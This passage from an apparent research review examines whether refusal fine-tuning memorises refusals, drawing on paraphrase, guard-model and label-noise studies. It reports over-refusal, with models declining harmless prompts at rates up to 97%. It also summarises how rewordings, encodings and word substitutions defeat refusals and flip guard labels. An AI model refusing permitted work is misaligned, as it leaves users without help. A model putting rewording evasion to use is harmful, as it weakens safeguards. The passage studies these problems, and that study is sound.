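Kopiczko and colleagues found a case in which an exact fit was not a danger sign. They fine-tuned three models on long worked solutions, always for 51,200 training steps, so runs with more passes over the data used fewer different examples. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. "Tokens matched" is the share of tokens in the training solutions that OLMo 3 predicted correctly, given the text before them.

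| Passes | Different examples | Tokens matched, OLMo 3 7B | Accuracy, OLMo 3 7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy more than doubled as OLMo 3 approached an exact fit, even though its loss on held-out solutions rose. With further passes, OLMo 3 levelled off and the two Qwen models got worse, so the researchers recommend near-perfect token matching as a signal to stop. Error was therefore near its lowest around the exact fit, where it should peak under the hypothesis. The number of different examples also changed from row to row, so these results don't isolate the effect of training time.

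Much of the gain from repetition came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass over 51,200 examples, OLMo 3 completed only 31% of its answers to the science questions within the length limit. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it completed 99%. Accuracy among completed answers was 43% after the single pass and 41% after the 16 passes. Refusals are short, so a model learning to refuse has little to gain in this way. The experiment shows that fitting the training data exactly can be harmless, but it gives no reason to expect repetition to improve refusals.

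The researchers also found that OLMo 3 did about as well when trained on solutions with wrong final answers as on correct ones, which complicates the idea of label noise. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have made them useful anyway. Most of the text in a long answer can be worth learning from even if the conclusion is wrong. A wrong topic label gives the model nothing else to learn from, and a helpful reply mistakenly paired with a harmful prompt is arguably worse, because the entire reply is wrong for that prompt.

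### Memorised answers and changed questions

A model can also learn the general rule before it memorises anything. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included wrong sums. By step 4,000, they gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of even the mislabelled problems. They later memorised the wrong answers but stayed almost perfect on new problems. Fitting wrong labels hurt these models' performance far less than it hurt Qwen2.5-7B's on the news items. Addition follows an exact rule, which may be easier to keep separate from exceptions than a judgement about news topics.

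A model's performance before it memorises its training data is a good predictor of how well it generalises. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems with different learning rates, dataset sizes and numbers of training passes. Several runs reached near-perfect training accuracy but had very different test accuracy, so training accuracy alone was a poor predictor. The researchers also measured how often the model solved each training problem before it began to copy the training solution. The average of this measure explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy. The measure also identified fragile answers, because small additions to the prompt lowered accuracy much more on problems that the model hadn't solved before memorising them.

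Developers could similarly check whether a model declines a training prompt in its own words before it starts reproducing the stock refusal. This measure may be less informative for refusals, since a model that tends to refuse in general would also score high.

The closest parallel to the paraphrase gap comes from logic puzzles. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned two models on puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. They then changed either the wording of the training puzzles, such as the characters' names or the order of their statements, or the logic, so that the answer was different. Models that fitted their training puzzles almost exactly often failed on the altered versions. Changes to the logic generally lowered accuracy more than changes to the wording, which suggests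 that the models could apply much of what they had learned to new phrasings.

Xie and colleagues score memorisation as the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not consistently after changes. In Llama3-8B, this score rose over training, while the failure rate among solved puzzles fell and accuracy on new puzzles kept improving. Suppose a model at first solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails on altered versions of 80% of those, giving a score of 16%. If it later solves 90% and fails on altered versions of half of those, its score rises to 45%, even though its solutions have become more reliable.

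The same thing could happen with refusals. As a model approaches an exact fit, the paraphrase gap could widen simply because the model now declines nearly all its training prompts, even if a growing share of those refusals persist after rewording. Experimenters looking for a peak should therefore also measure how often a model that declines a prompt also declines its paraphrases.

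## How often do refusals change when a prompt is reworded?

How often refusals change depends on the model, the type of rewording and what researchers count as a change. In a 2026 test, a 27-billion-parameter language model complied with 17% of harmful requests in their original wording and 25% after rewording. Most of that increase came from rewordings that also added new content to the request. Models that wrongly refuse harmless prompts at the same rate may differ a lot in how consistent they are across rewordings, but the main attempt to measure this doesn't directly count changed decisions.

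### Three different measurements

Studies of rewording measure three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Lost refusals.** A model declines a harmful prompt but complies with a reworded version. The paraphrase gap measures this when the original prompts come from the model's training data.
- **Inconsistent refusals.** A model declines one wording of a harmless request and answers another.
- **Classifier flips.** A guard model, which is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, changes its label when the wording changes.

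A model can score well on one of these measures and still have a serious problem that the measure misses. For example, a model that refuses every prompt is perfectly consistent and never loses a refusal when a prompt is reworded, but it is useless.

The gap between two refusal rates can also understate how many decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts and 80 of their rewordings, the gap is zero, but as many as 40 decisions could have changed, 20 in each direction. Researchers have to compare decisions prompt by prompt to count these changes.

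### Rewording harmful prompts

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewritten versions of each request. Some versions change the style or language, some encode the request, and some add new content. A response counts as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it starts with an apology.

In eight models from 2023 and 2024, the effect of a change in style varied a lot. Turning an instruction into a question changed the compliance rate by between −13 and +2 percentage points, depending on the model. Slang changed it by between −11 and +12 points, while another style raised it in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. (A rate of 30% on 440 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.)

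Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoSafe*, tested 19 of these rewordings on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

| System prompt | Compliance, original wording | Compliance, average over 19 rewordings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 25.4% | 8.3 |
| Generic "helpful assistant" prompt | 13.2% | 25.4% | 12.2 |
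| Detailed instructions for supportive refusals | 13.6% | 19.0% | 5.4 |

Without a system prompt, the model complied with an average of 45% of requests under the five rewordings that add content. The other 14 rewordings averaged about 18%, barely above the rate for the original wording. But those 14 include four codes, and the model complied with only 4.7% of requests in one of them, perhaps because it had trouble reading the code. If it complied with no requests in the other three codes, the ten plain changes of style or language would average about 25%, so the average for plain rewordings is at most about 8 points above the rate for the original wording.

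Barmina and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 7,019 harmful prompts, using LoRA at rank 1 and five passes over the data. They drew the training answers from 14 handwritten refusals that each offered emotional support and pointed to outside help. The fine-tuned model complied with none of SORRY-Bench's original prompts and with 9 of 22,971 reworded ones across all three system prompts.

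The fine-tuned model's refusals got much worse on a different test, XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound alarming with harmful prompts built on the same sentence patterns. It refused only 17% of the harmful prompts, down from 59% before fine-tuning. It also refused fewer of the harmless ones (3.6%, down from 13.2%), so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treats XSTest's harmful prompts as outside the five subject areas it was trained on, such as self-harm and weapons. This is probably not the full explanation, because SORRY-Bench also covers many subjects outside those areas. The two tests used different models to score the responses, which may account for some of the discrepancy. In any case, a model can refuse one set of prompts and their rewordings at almost the same rate and still fail on harmful prompts written another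 way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that rewording a prompt often undid the refusal. They also found that adding reworded examples to the fine-tuning data largely prevented this but increased false refusals.

### What developers report about current models

Developers' published tests often use adversarial prompts, which are harder than ordinary paraphrases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Comparing refusal rates on the two halves would be a good test of whether refusals extend beyond the kinds of wording used in training.

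OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI says it expected older models to score lower because attackers had designed the prompts in its fixed test set to defeat those models.

Newer models don't always do better on harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. Anthropic had reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most single harmful requests and had one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. These overall results don't isolate the effect of wording.

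### Inconsistent refusals of harmless prompts

A false refusal rate doesn't measure how consistently a model treats different wordings of the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts, and each prompt comes in six wordings. The share of prompts for which it refuses some wordings and answers others could be zero, if it always treats all six alike, or about 26%, if it refuses each wording independently at random.

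Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, call this kind of inconsistency semantic confusion. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from existing tests of false refusal, generated five paraphrases of each, and tested nine models.

They don't report how many groups had mixed decisions. For each refused prompt, they find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They compare the refused prompt with these five on the model's internal representations of the words, the probabilities it gives those words, and its overall uncertainty about each prompt. The average difference is the refused prompt's confusion index, and the confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. The table shows six of the nine models.

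| Model | False refusal rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost exactly the same share of harmless prompts, but the confusion rate is about 41% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the false refusal rate does not show how unstable a model's refusals are.

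This is plausible, but the confusion rate exaggerates the differences between models. The two models' average indexes, 0.737 and 0.670, are in a range where a small difference greatly changes how many prompts reach 0.75. The neighbours can also come from any group of paraphrases, so a high index doesn't prove that the model accepted another wording of the same request. The index also rises as the refused prompt and its neighbours become *less* alike to the model, which is an odd way to measure contradictions between near-identical prompts.

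Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals had a lower confusion rate on risky-looking paraphrases than on safer-looking ones. But the four main groups they compare contain only 11 to 32 refused prompts each. Among prompts that were close in meaning to the original but shared few words with it, the confusion rate was about 28% for risky-looking prompts and 27% for safer-looking ones. Shared wording seems to explain the pattern better than risk does.

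Anonto and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "cannot". Xie, Qi and colleagues compared this kind of search with human judgements on SORRY-Bench and found an agreement score of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A small language model fine-tuned on human judgements scored 0.81. Some apparent changes in refusals may therefore be changes in how a model phrases its answer.

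### Refusals near the training wording

Xue and colleagues measured how refusals spread from known training prompts. They fine-tuned models on harmful prompts paired with refusals and on ordinary helpful examples. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt, keep the rest, and rewrite the result at three increasing distances from the original. All the test prompts were therefore harmless, so every refusal in this table is a false refusal.

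| Harmless version of a training prompt | Llama 3, before fine-tuning | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before fine-tuning | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any number of details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

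The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before fine-tuning. The Llama 2 model was an ordinary chat version, which the researchers trained to refuse even after it had started to agree.

Rewording alone lowered the fine-tuned models' refusal rates by less than one percentage point. Dropping details had a much larger effect. A model that had memorised only its exact training prompts wouldn't refuse so many harmless versions of them, so these models had learned something far too broad. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword, but that probably doesn't explain a change as large as 4% to 71%.

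This is some evidence against the idea that safety fine-tuning ties refusals to exact wordings. But the paraphrase gap concerns harmful rewordings, and Xue and colleagues didn't test those at the same three distances. Their results also depend heavily on the mix of training data. When they trained Llama 3 on refusals without any helpful examples, it refused at least 96% of the harmless prompts at every distance, so rewording rarely changed whether it refused.

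### Guard models

Some AI products use guard models to catch harmful text that the main model fails to refuse. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models by rewording AI responses, not users' prompts. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labelled the second refusal unsafe.

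Pinneri and Louizos counted a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed its label. At most 0.8% of the responses that the guard models had confidently called safe flipped, compared with 36% to 75% of those they had confidently called unsafe. Several of the rates for the unsafe group are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the group was small.

This measure also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, a response with ten paraphrases would flip 65% of the time. The flip rates are therefore more relevant to a user who can try many wordings than to one who tries only one.

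Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guard models to give every paraphrase in a group a similar score. The average flip rate fell in all six models, for example from 45% to 25% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. These averages weight the safe, ambiguous and unsafe groups equally, whatever their sizes. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose in five of the six.

Training each group towards its plain average score reduced flips even more in some cases, but it lowered accuracy, apparently by pushing scores towards "safe". A language model can make the opposite error by becoming consistent through refusing everything.

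The improvement only partly extended to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. After the training, the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models flipped less often on responses they had confidently rated unsafe. But flips among responses confidently rated safe rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

### Are larger models more consistent?

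Larger models are often more consistent on ordinary questions, but greater accuracy may explain much of this. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used other language models to write two paraphrases of each multiple-choice question, then presented all three versions with the options in eight different orders. For each question, Choi calculated a model's accuracy on each wording and the standard deviation across the three. The table gives the average standard deviation in percentage points, calculated from Choi's consistency scores. A lower figure means the wording affected accuracy less.

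| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: variation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |

The Llama results exaggerate the benefit of size, because Choi selected questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent. The larger Qwen3 model was more consistent than the smaller one on general knowledge but less consistent on maths, where it was also slightly less accurate. A model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to vary. One that is consistently wrong also scores well on consistency, which may be why Mistral 7B, with an accuracy of only 34%, varied less in maths than Llama 3.1 8B (15.1 points).

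*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests refusals more directly. It measures how often five Qwen3.5 models refuse harmful prompts before and after word substitutions. In one set of prompts, the substitutions lowered refusal rates by 16 to 20 percentage points in the two smallest models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) and by 8 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On XSTest's harmful prompts, they lowered refusal rates by 16 points in the smallest model and 24 in the largest. The margins of error overlap, so the largest model's refusals may not be more fragile than the smallest's, but there is no sign on those prompts that they are sturdier.

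A lost refusal also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. In the first set of prompts, another AI model judged whether the largest model's responses were harmful, and the substitutions raised the harmful share by only 0.4 points. The model may have answered safely, or the new words may have made the request milder. Either case lowers the refusal rate just as a real safety failure would.

Neither comparison tests for double descent, because neither measures how closely the models fit their training data. Larger models in a family may also have been trained differently from smaller ones.

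### Why these figures can't identify memorised refusals

Most of these studies tested finished models whose training prompts are unknown. If such a model refuses a test prompt but answers a rewording, it might have memorised a refusal to a very similar training prompt, or it might have learned a general rule that doesn't cover certain ways of writing. The proposed link with double descent requires memorisation, but the refusal is lost in either case.

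The studies with known training prompts don't resolve this either. Barmina and colleagues found that 37 of SORRY-Bench's original prompts were also in their training data, so they removed those prompts and their rewordings. This made the test fairer, but the removed prompts could have been used to measure the paraphrase gap directly. Xue and colleagues reworded only harmless versions of their training prompts.

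The new prompts suggested earlier for splitting the paraphrase gap could also separate these two explanations, as these hypothetical refusal rates show:

| Harmful prompts | If refusals are memorised | If a general rule has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 98% | 98% |
| Rewordings of training prompts | 70% | 75% |
| New prompts in the same style | 72% | 96% |
| Rewordings of new prompts | 70% | 74% |

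Both models have a large paraphrase gap, but only the one with memorised refusals does badly on new prompts in the familiar style. Experimenters would also have to repeat the test at different capacities or training times to connect that failure to the interpolation threshold. Barmina and colleagues used a single LoRA rank and evaluated only the final checkpoint, so their results can't show whether the gap rises and falls as a model learns to fit its refusals.

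## Is safety fine-tuning near the threshold, and do its results show a peak?

Most safety fine-tuning is probably not near the threshold, and the published results show no clear peak. A fully fine-tuned model has far more capacity than it needs to fit a refusal dataset, although a small LoRA adapter trained on a large dataset could be close to the threshold. Developers also tend to stop training before the model reproduces its training answers exactly. But none of the studies below measures the paraphrase gap while varying capacity or training time, so a peak in that gap could exist without appearing in their results.

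### A rough estimate in bits

Pretraining falls short of the threshold because it uses far more text than a model can store, whereas refusal training uses far less. Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained from scratch. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits. If a refusal has 100 tokens and each token carries 2 bits, 256 refusals contain about 51,000 bits, or 0.0002% of that capacity.

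LoRA adapters are much smaller. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the adapters' capacity by training them on random strings. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4 bits per trainable weight and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.4. Rank-1 adapters on two larger pretrained models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and these figures were still rising when training ended. The researchers estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million weights and can hold at least 80 million bits.

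The table compares four cases, all assuming 2 bits per token. The third is a real experiment from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The experiment added up to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained a rank-4 adapter, which works out at about 2.1 million weights.

| What is trained | Training answers | Capacity (bits) | Information in the answers (bits) | Share of capacity |
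|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 256 of 100 tokens | 25 billion | 51,000 | 0.0002% |
| Rank-16 adapter, 40 million weights | 21,000 of 100 tokens | 80 million | 4.2 million | 5% |
| Bianchi and colleagues' rank-4 adapter | 22,000 of 100 tokens | 1.1 to 4.2 million | 4.4 million | 105% to 400% |
| Adapter with 20 million weights | 100,000 of 200 tokens | 40 to 72 million | 40 million | 56% to 100% |

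The last two rows suggest that a small adapter could be close to the threshold, or short of it. But the table depends on several assumptions:

- **Bits per weight.** The figure depends on where the adapter goes. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues measured 2.27 bits per weight for adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 0.53 for adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Bianchi and colleagues adapted only attention layers, hence the wide range in the third row. The upper figure in the fourth row uses 3.6 bits per weight.
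- **Bits per token.** Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the usual figure for language-model datasets at about 1 bit, which would halve the last column. Refusals probably contain even less, because Liu and colleagues found that language models predict the wording of safety answers more easily than that of general answers.
- **Answer length.** The lengths are guesses, and doubling them would double the last column.
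- **What counts as a fit.** The table assumes that the model has to reproduce every answer word for word.

Declining the right prompts takes far less capacity. If 1,000 of 21,000 training prompts get a refusal, with no pattern to which ones, recording the choice would take only about 5,800 bits. By this definition, even the smallest adapter in the table has more than enough capacity. The fine-tuning run by Barmina and colleagues, described in the previous section, lies between these two definitions. They used 14 handwritten refusals for 7,019 prompts. If they matched refusals to prompts at random, remembering the pairings would take about 27,000 bits.

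### Why the threshold has to be measured

We can check this kind of estimate against Ma's news experiment, in which a fifth of 5,000 topic labels were wrong. Recording which labels were wrong takes about 3,600 bits, and recording what they were changed to takes at most a few thousand more. The rank-1 adapter had about 92,000 weights, which could hold 49,000 bits even at the low figure for attention layers, but it fitted almost none of the wrong labels. At rank 8 the adapter could hold about 390,000 bits, at least fifty times what recording the wrong labels takes, but training accuracy was still only 90%.

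The main reason is probably training time. Ma made 20 passes over the data, while Tan and colleagues made at least 160 to reach their figures for pretrained models. Capacity in bits is what a model can store after very long training, and fine-tuning rarely lasts that long. In the experiments that repeated text during pretraining, the peak likewise appeared far below capacity, when the repeated text took up about 1% of it or less. A share of 5%, as in the table's second row, therefore doesn't show that a run is safely past the threshold.

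Thinking Machines Lab saw the same dependence on time in supervised fine-tuning. Adapters of every rank learned at about the same speed at first, and the lower-rank ones then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so there was no obvious point at which they became full.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a better measure of the information a model takes in. It adds up the bits needed to encode each example using the model as it stood before training on that example, then subtracts the bits needed to encode the same data using the final model. This measure could replace the guess about bits per token, but it wouldn't locate the threshold either. To locate it, a developer has to measure how well the model fits its training set, by counting the training prompts it declines and the refusal tokens it predicts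 correctly.

### Why training usually stops short

Safety fine-tuning tends to be brief. Bianchi and colleagues made four passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 500 held-out examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) used three passes in a similar experiment.

A model can learn a task in three passes over the training data while memorising almost nothing about individual examples. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on 2,000 addition problems and used adapters trained on other problems to estimate how much of its improvement was specific to those 2,000. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to its training problems, or about a tenth of a bit per problem.

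The adapter memorises more when answers are unpredictable. In another task, the researchers planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data. After three passes, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the dataset and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. No general rule predicts a wrong safety label either, so a few passes might leave most isolated labelling errors only partly memorised, while errors repeated across many similar prompts could be memorised more fully.

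Some developers also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to decline requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. On harmless prompts, they trained the model to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, rather than to imitate a particular answer, so it had no new text to memorise. But they trained the refusals in the ordinary way, so the penalty wouldn't directly stop the model from memorising them.

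Reinforcement learning provides even less to memorise. Thinking Machines Lab argues that common methods yield about 1 bit of information per attempted answer, because the model receives only a score. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each would then provide at most 320,000 bits, whereas even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in planted two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded. A model that already refuses sometimes, however, will produce refusals often enough to be rewarded, and one bit per attempt is enough to record whether to decline a prompt. A model trained with reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to memorise refusals word for word, but it could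 still memorise which prompts to refuse.

### How noisy are safety labels?

Label noise makes the peak larger and often determines whether there is one at all. Safety labels are fairly noisy on borderline prompts and probably much cleaner on blatant ones.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the labels that different language models gave to samples from BeaverTails, a dataset built for preference training. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of samples. People probably disagree more, because earlier studies found that language models agree with one another more than human annotators do on safety tasks.

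If two annotators make independent mistakes equally often, a disagreement rate of 10% to 20% implies a lower error rate, about 5% to 11% for each annotator. Image networks showed no peak over training time when label noise was below 2.5%, and a clear one at 10%, so this range is above the first level and around the second. Annotators' mistakes aren't independent, though, and some disagreements reflect different views about what is harmful. Even those principled disagreements would act as noise in training, because the model isn't given information about who labelled each prompt.

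Other studies found that agreement depends heavily on the prompts:

- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that people who relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, changed 27.5% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that a strong guard model got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.
- *IndicSafe* (2026) compares an AI judge with human annotators. Their agreement score was 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on ambiguous prompts, out of a maximum of 1.
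- In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 of 1,050 prompt–response pairs as harmful and another marked 103. They must have disagreed on at least 58 pairs, or 5.5%.

Labels in the second and third of these studies came from evaluations, not from fine-tuning data. For fine-tuning, developers usually start with prompts they already consider harmful and generate a refusal for each, which should rule out many errors. The remaining errors are more likely to be refusals of harmless prompts. Pham and colleagues found some of these in the dataset Bianchi and colleagues created. In one, the answer to "Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky" begins "No" and warns that robbery is a crime.

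Correcting noisy labels may not help much. When *Paved with True Intents* trained safety classifiers on the new labels instead of the old ones, the average score on held-out tests rose only from 0.800 to 0.811. Some of the new labels may also be wrong, since the annotators agreed only moderately.

### What happens as developers add refusals?

Pham and colleagues report the most detailed results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, chosen either at random or in equal numbers from each category of harm. A scoring model rated the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over several runs, with the reported margins.

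| Safety examples | Harmfulness, random choice | Harmfulness, balanced choice | Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 50.7% ± 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 38.7% ± 3.3 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 27.4% ± 3.7 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 14.4% ± 2.1 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 10.5% ± 1.4 |
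| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 7.1% ± 0.9 |

Harmfulness falls at every step, with no sign of a peak. Some other ways of choosing examples produced small reversals. With one, unsafe responses rose from 13.1% at 250 examples to 15.2% at 350. But the researchers ran those methods only once at each size, and the rise is no larger than the margins for random choice at similar sizes.

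With random choice, the margins are widest at 150 examples on both measures. This seems to fit prediction 4, that training runs differ most at the threshold, but there is a simpler explanation. Harmfulness falls fastest between 100 and 150 examples, so a slightly better or worse selection makes the most difference there. The average score also doesn't rise near that point, as it would have to for the results to support double descent.

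This experiment probably didn't cross the threshold for the whole dataset, because adding 1,000 safety examples makes the dataset only 5% larger. It could have crossed a threshold for the refusals alone, much as repeated text produced a peak while the model was far from fitting the rest of its data. If it did, the low average harmfulness at 1,000 examples suggests that any peak was small or fell between the sizes tested.

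Bianchi and colleagues saw the same general decline with up to 2,000 safety examples, and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce harmful responses substantially. False refusals rose, and with 2,000 examples the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

They also tested a change in wording, though they didn't measure a paraphrase gap. They trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests written as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Switching from questions to instructions is a systematic change, like photographing waterbirds on land in the earlier section's example, and it would make refusals less reliable at any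 distance from the threshold.

Liu and colleagues varied the share of safety data while keeping the total at 100,000 examples. False refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 63% with no safety data to 86% at a 50% share, dipped to 81% at 70%, and reached 97% at 100%. With so few prompts, the 5-point dip could easily be chance. The curve then climbs to its highest value, so it doesn't show double descent.

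### What happens as training continues?

López-Ávila and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 12 passes over their data, which included about 40,000 refusals. The table shows the version trained only on refusals. The last row averages two seeds.

| Checkpoint | Refusals of new harmful political prompts | Unsafe responses on three general tests | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
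| Before fine-tuning | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| After 4 passes | 84.8% | 0.1% | 74.0% |
| After 12 passes | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |

Tripling the number of passes changed almost nothing. But with ordinary harmless examples added to a similar set of refusals, false refusals fell from 25.2% after 4 passes to 13.2% after 12. The researchers report that later checkpoints often had fewer false refusals but more unsafe responses, although individual runs didn't move steadily in one direction.

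Unsafe responses rose late in training, as they would on the rising side of a peak. But false refusals fell at the same time, so the model could also have simply become less inclined to refuse. If it had instead memorised refusals, it would have kept declining its training prompts while complying with other harmful ones. The researchers couldn't have seen this pattern because they tested only held-out prompts.

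Small bumps between passes are weak evidence of a peak, because two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to 4.1 percentage points in refusals of political prompts and 8.0 points in false refusals. Twelve passes may also be too few to show a second descent. Small language models trained on the same text needed more than 200 passes before their loss came back down.

There is also evidence that refusals start out too broad rather than too narrow. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on safety data, the probability of a refusal rose early for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. They explain that harmful prompts are similar to one another to the model, so training on one raises the chance of refusing the others. If so, the paraphrase gap should be small at first and could widen only later, as the model learns which prompts it should answer. In grokking, by contrast, memorised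 answers come first.

### Would larger models reveal a peak?

Comparing models of different sizes is unlikely to reveal a peak for full fine-tuning. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could hold about 35,000 times the information in 256 refusals. In terms of capacity, every model a developer would consider using is probably on the same side of the threshold.

The published comparisons show no consistent effect of model size either. Bianchi and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they didn't study whether the number of safety examples needed depends on size. The word-substitution tests in the previous section gave mixed results for size.

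### How these studies could miss a peak

An experiment can miss a peak that falls between two of its settings. In the linear regression example with 100 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 1.0 with 50 features and 1.5 with 200. Someone who tested only those two sizes would see a slight rise and miss the errors above 9 in between. Pham and colleagues never more than doubled the number of safety examples from one setting to the next, so they could have missed only a fairly narrow peak. Comparisons of two model sizes, or of passes 4 and 12, could miss a wide one.

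A study can also stop at too low a rank to show the second descent. If Ma had stopped at the rank where LoRA can express any possible change to the adapted layers, the image model's loss would have fallen by only 6% of its earlier rise, and the curve would have looked flat. Most fine-tuning studies stop far below that rank.

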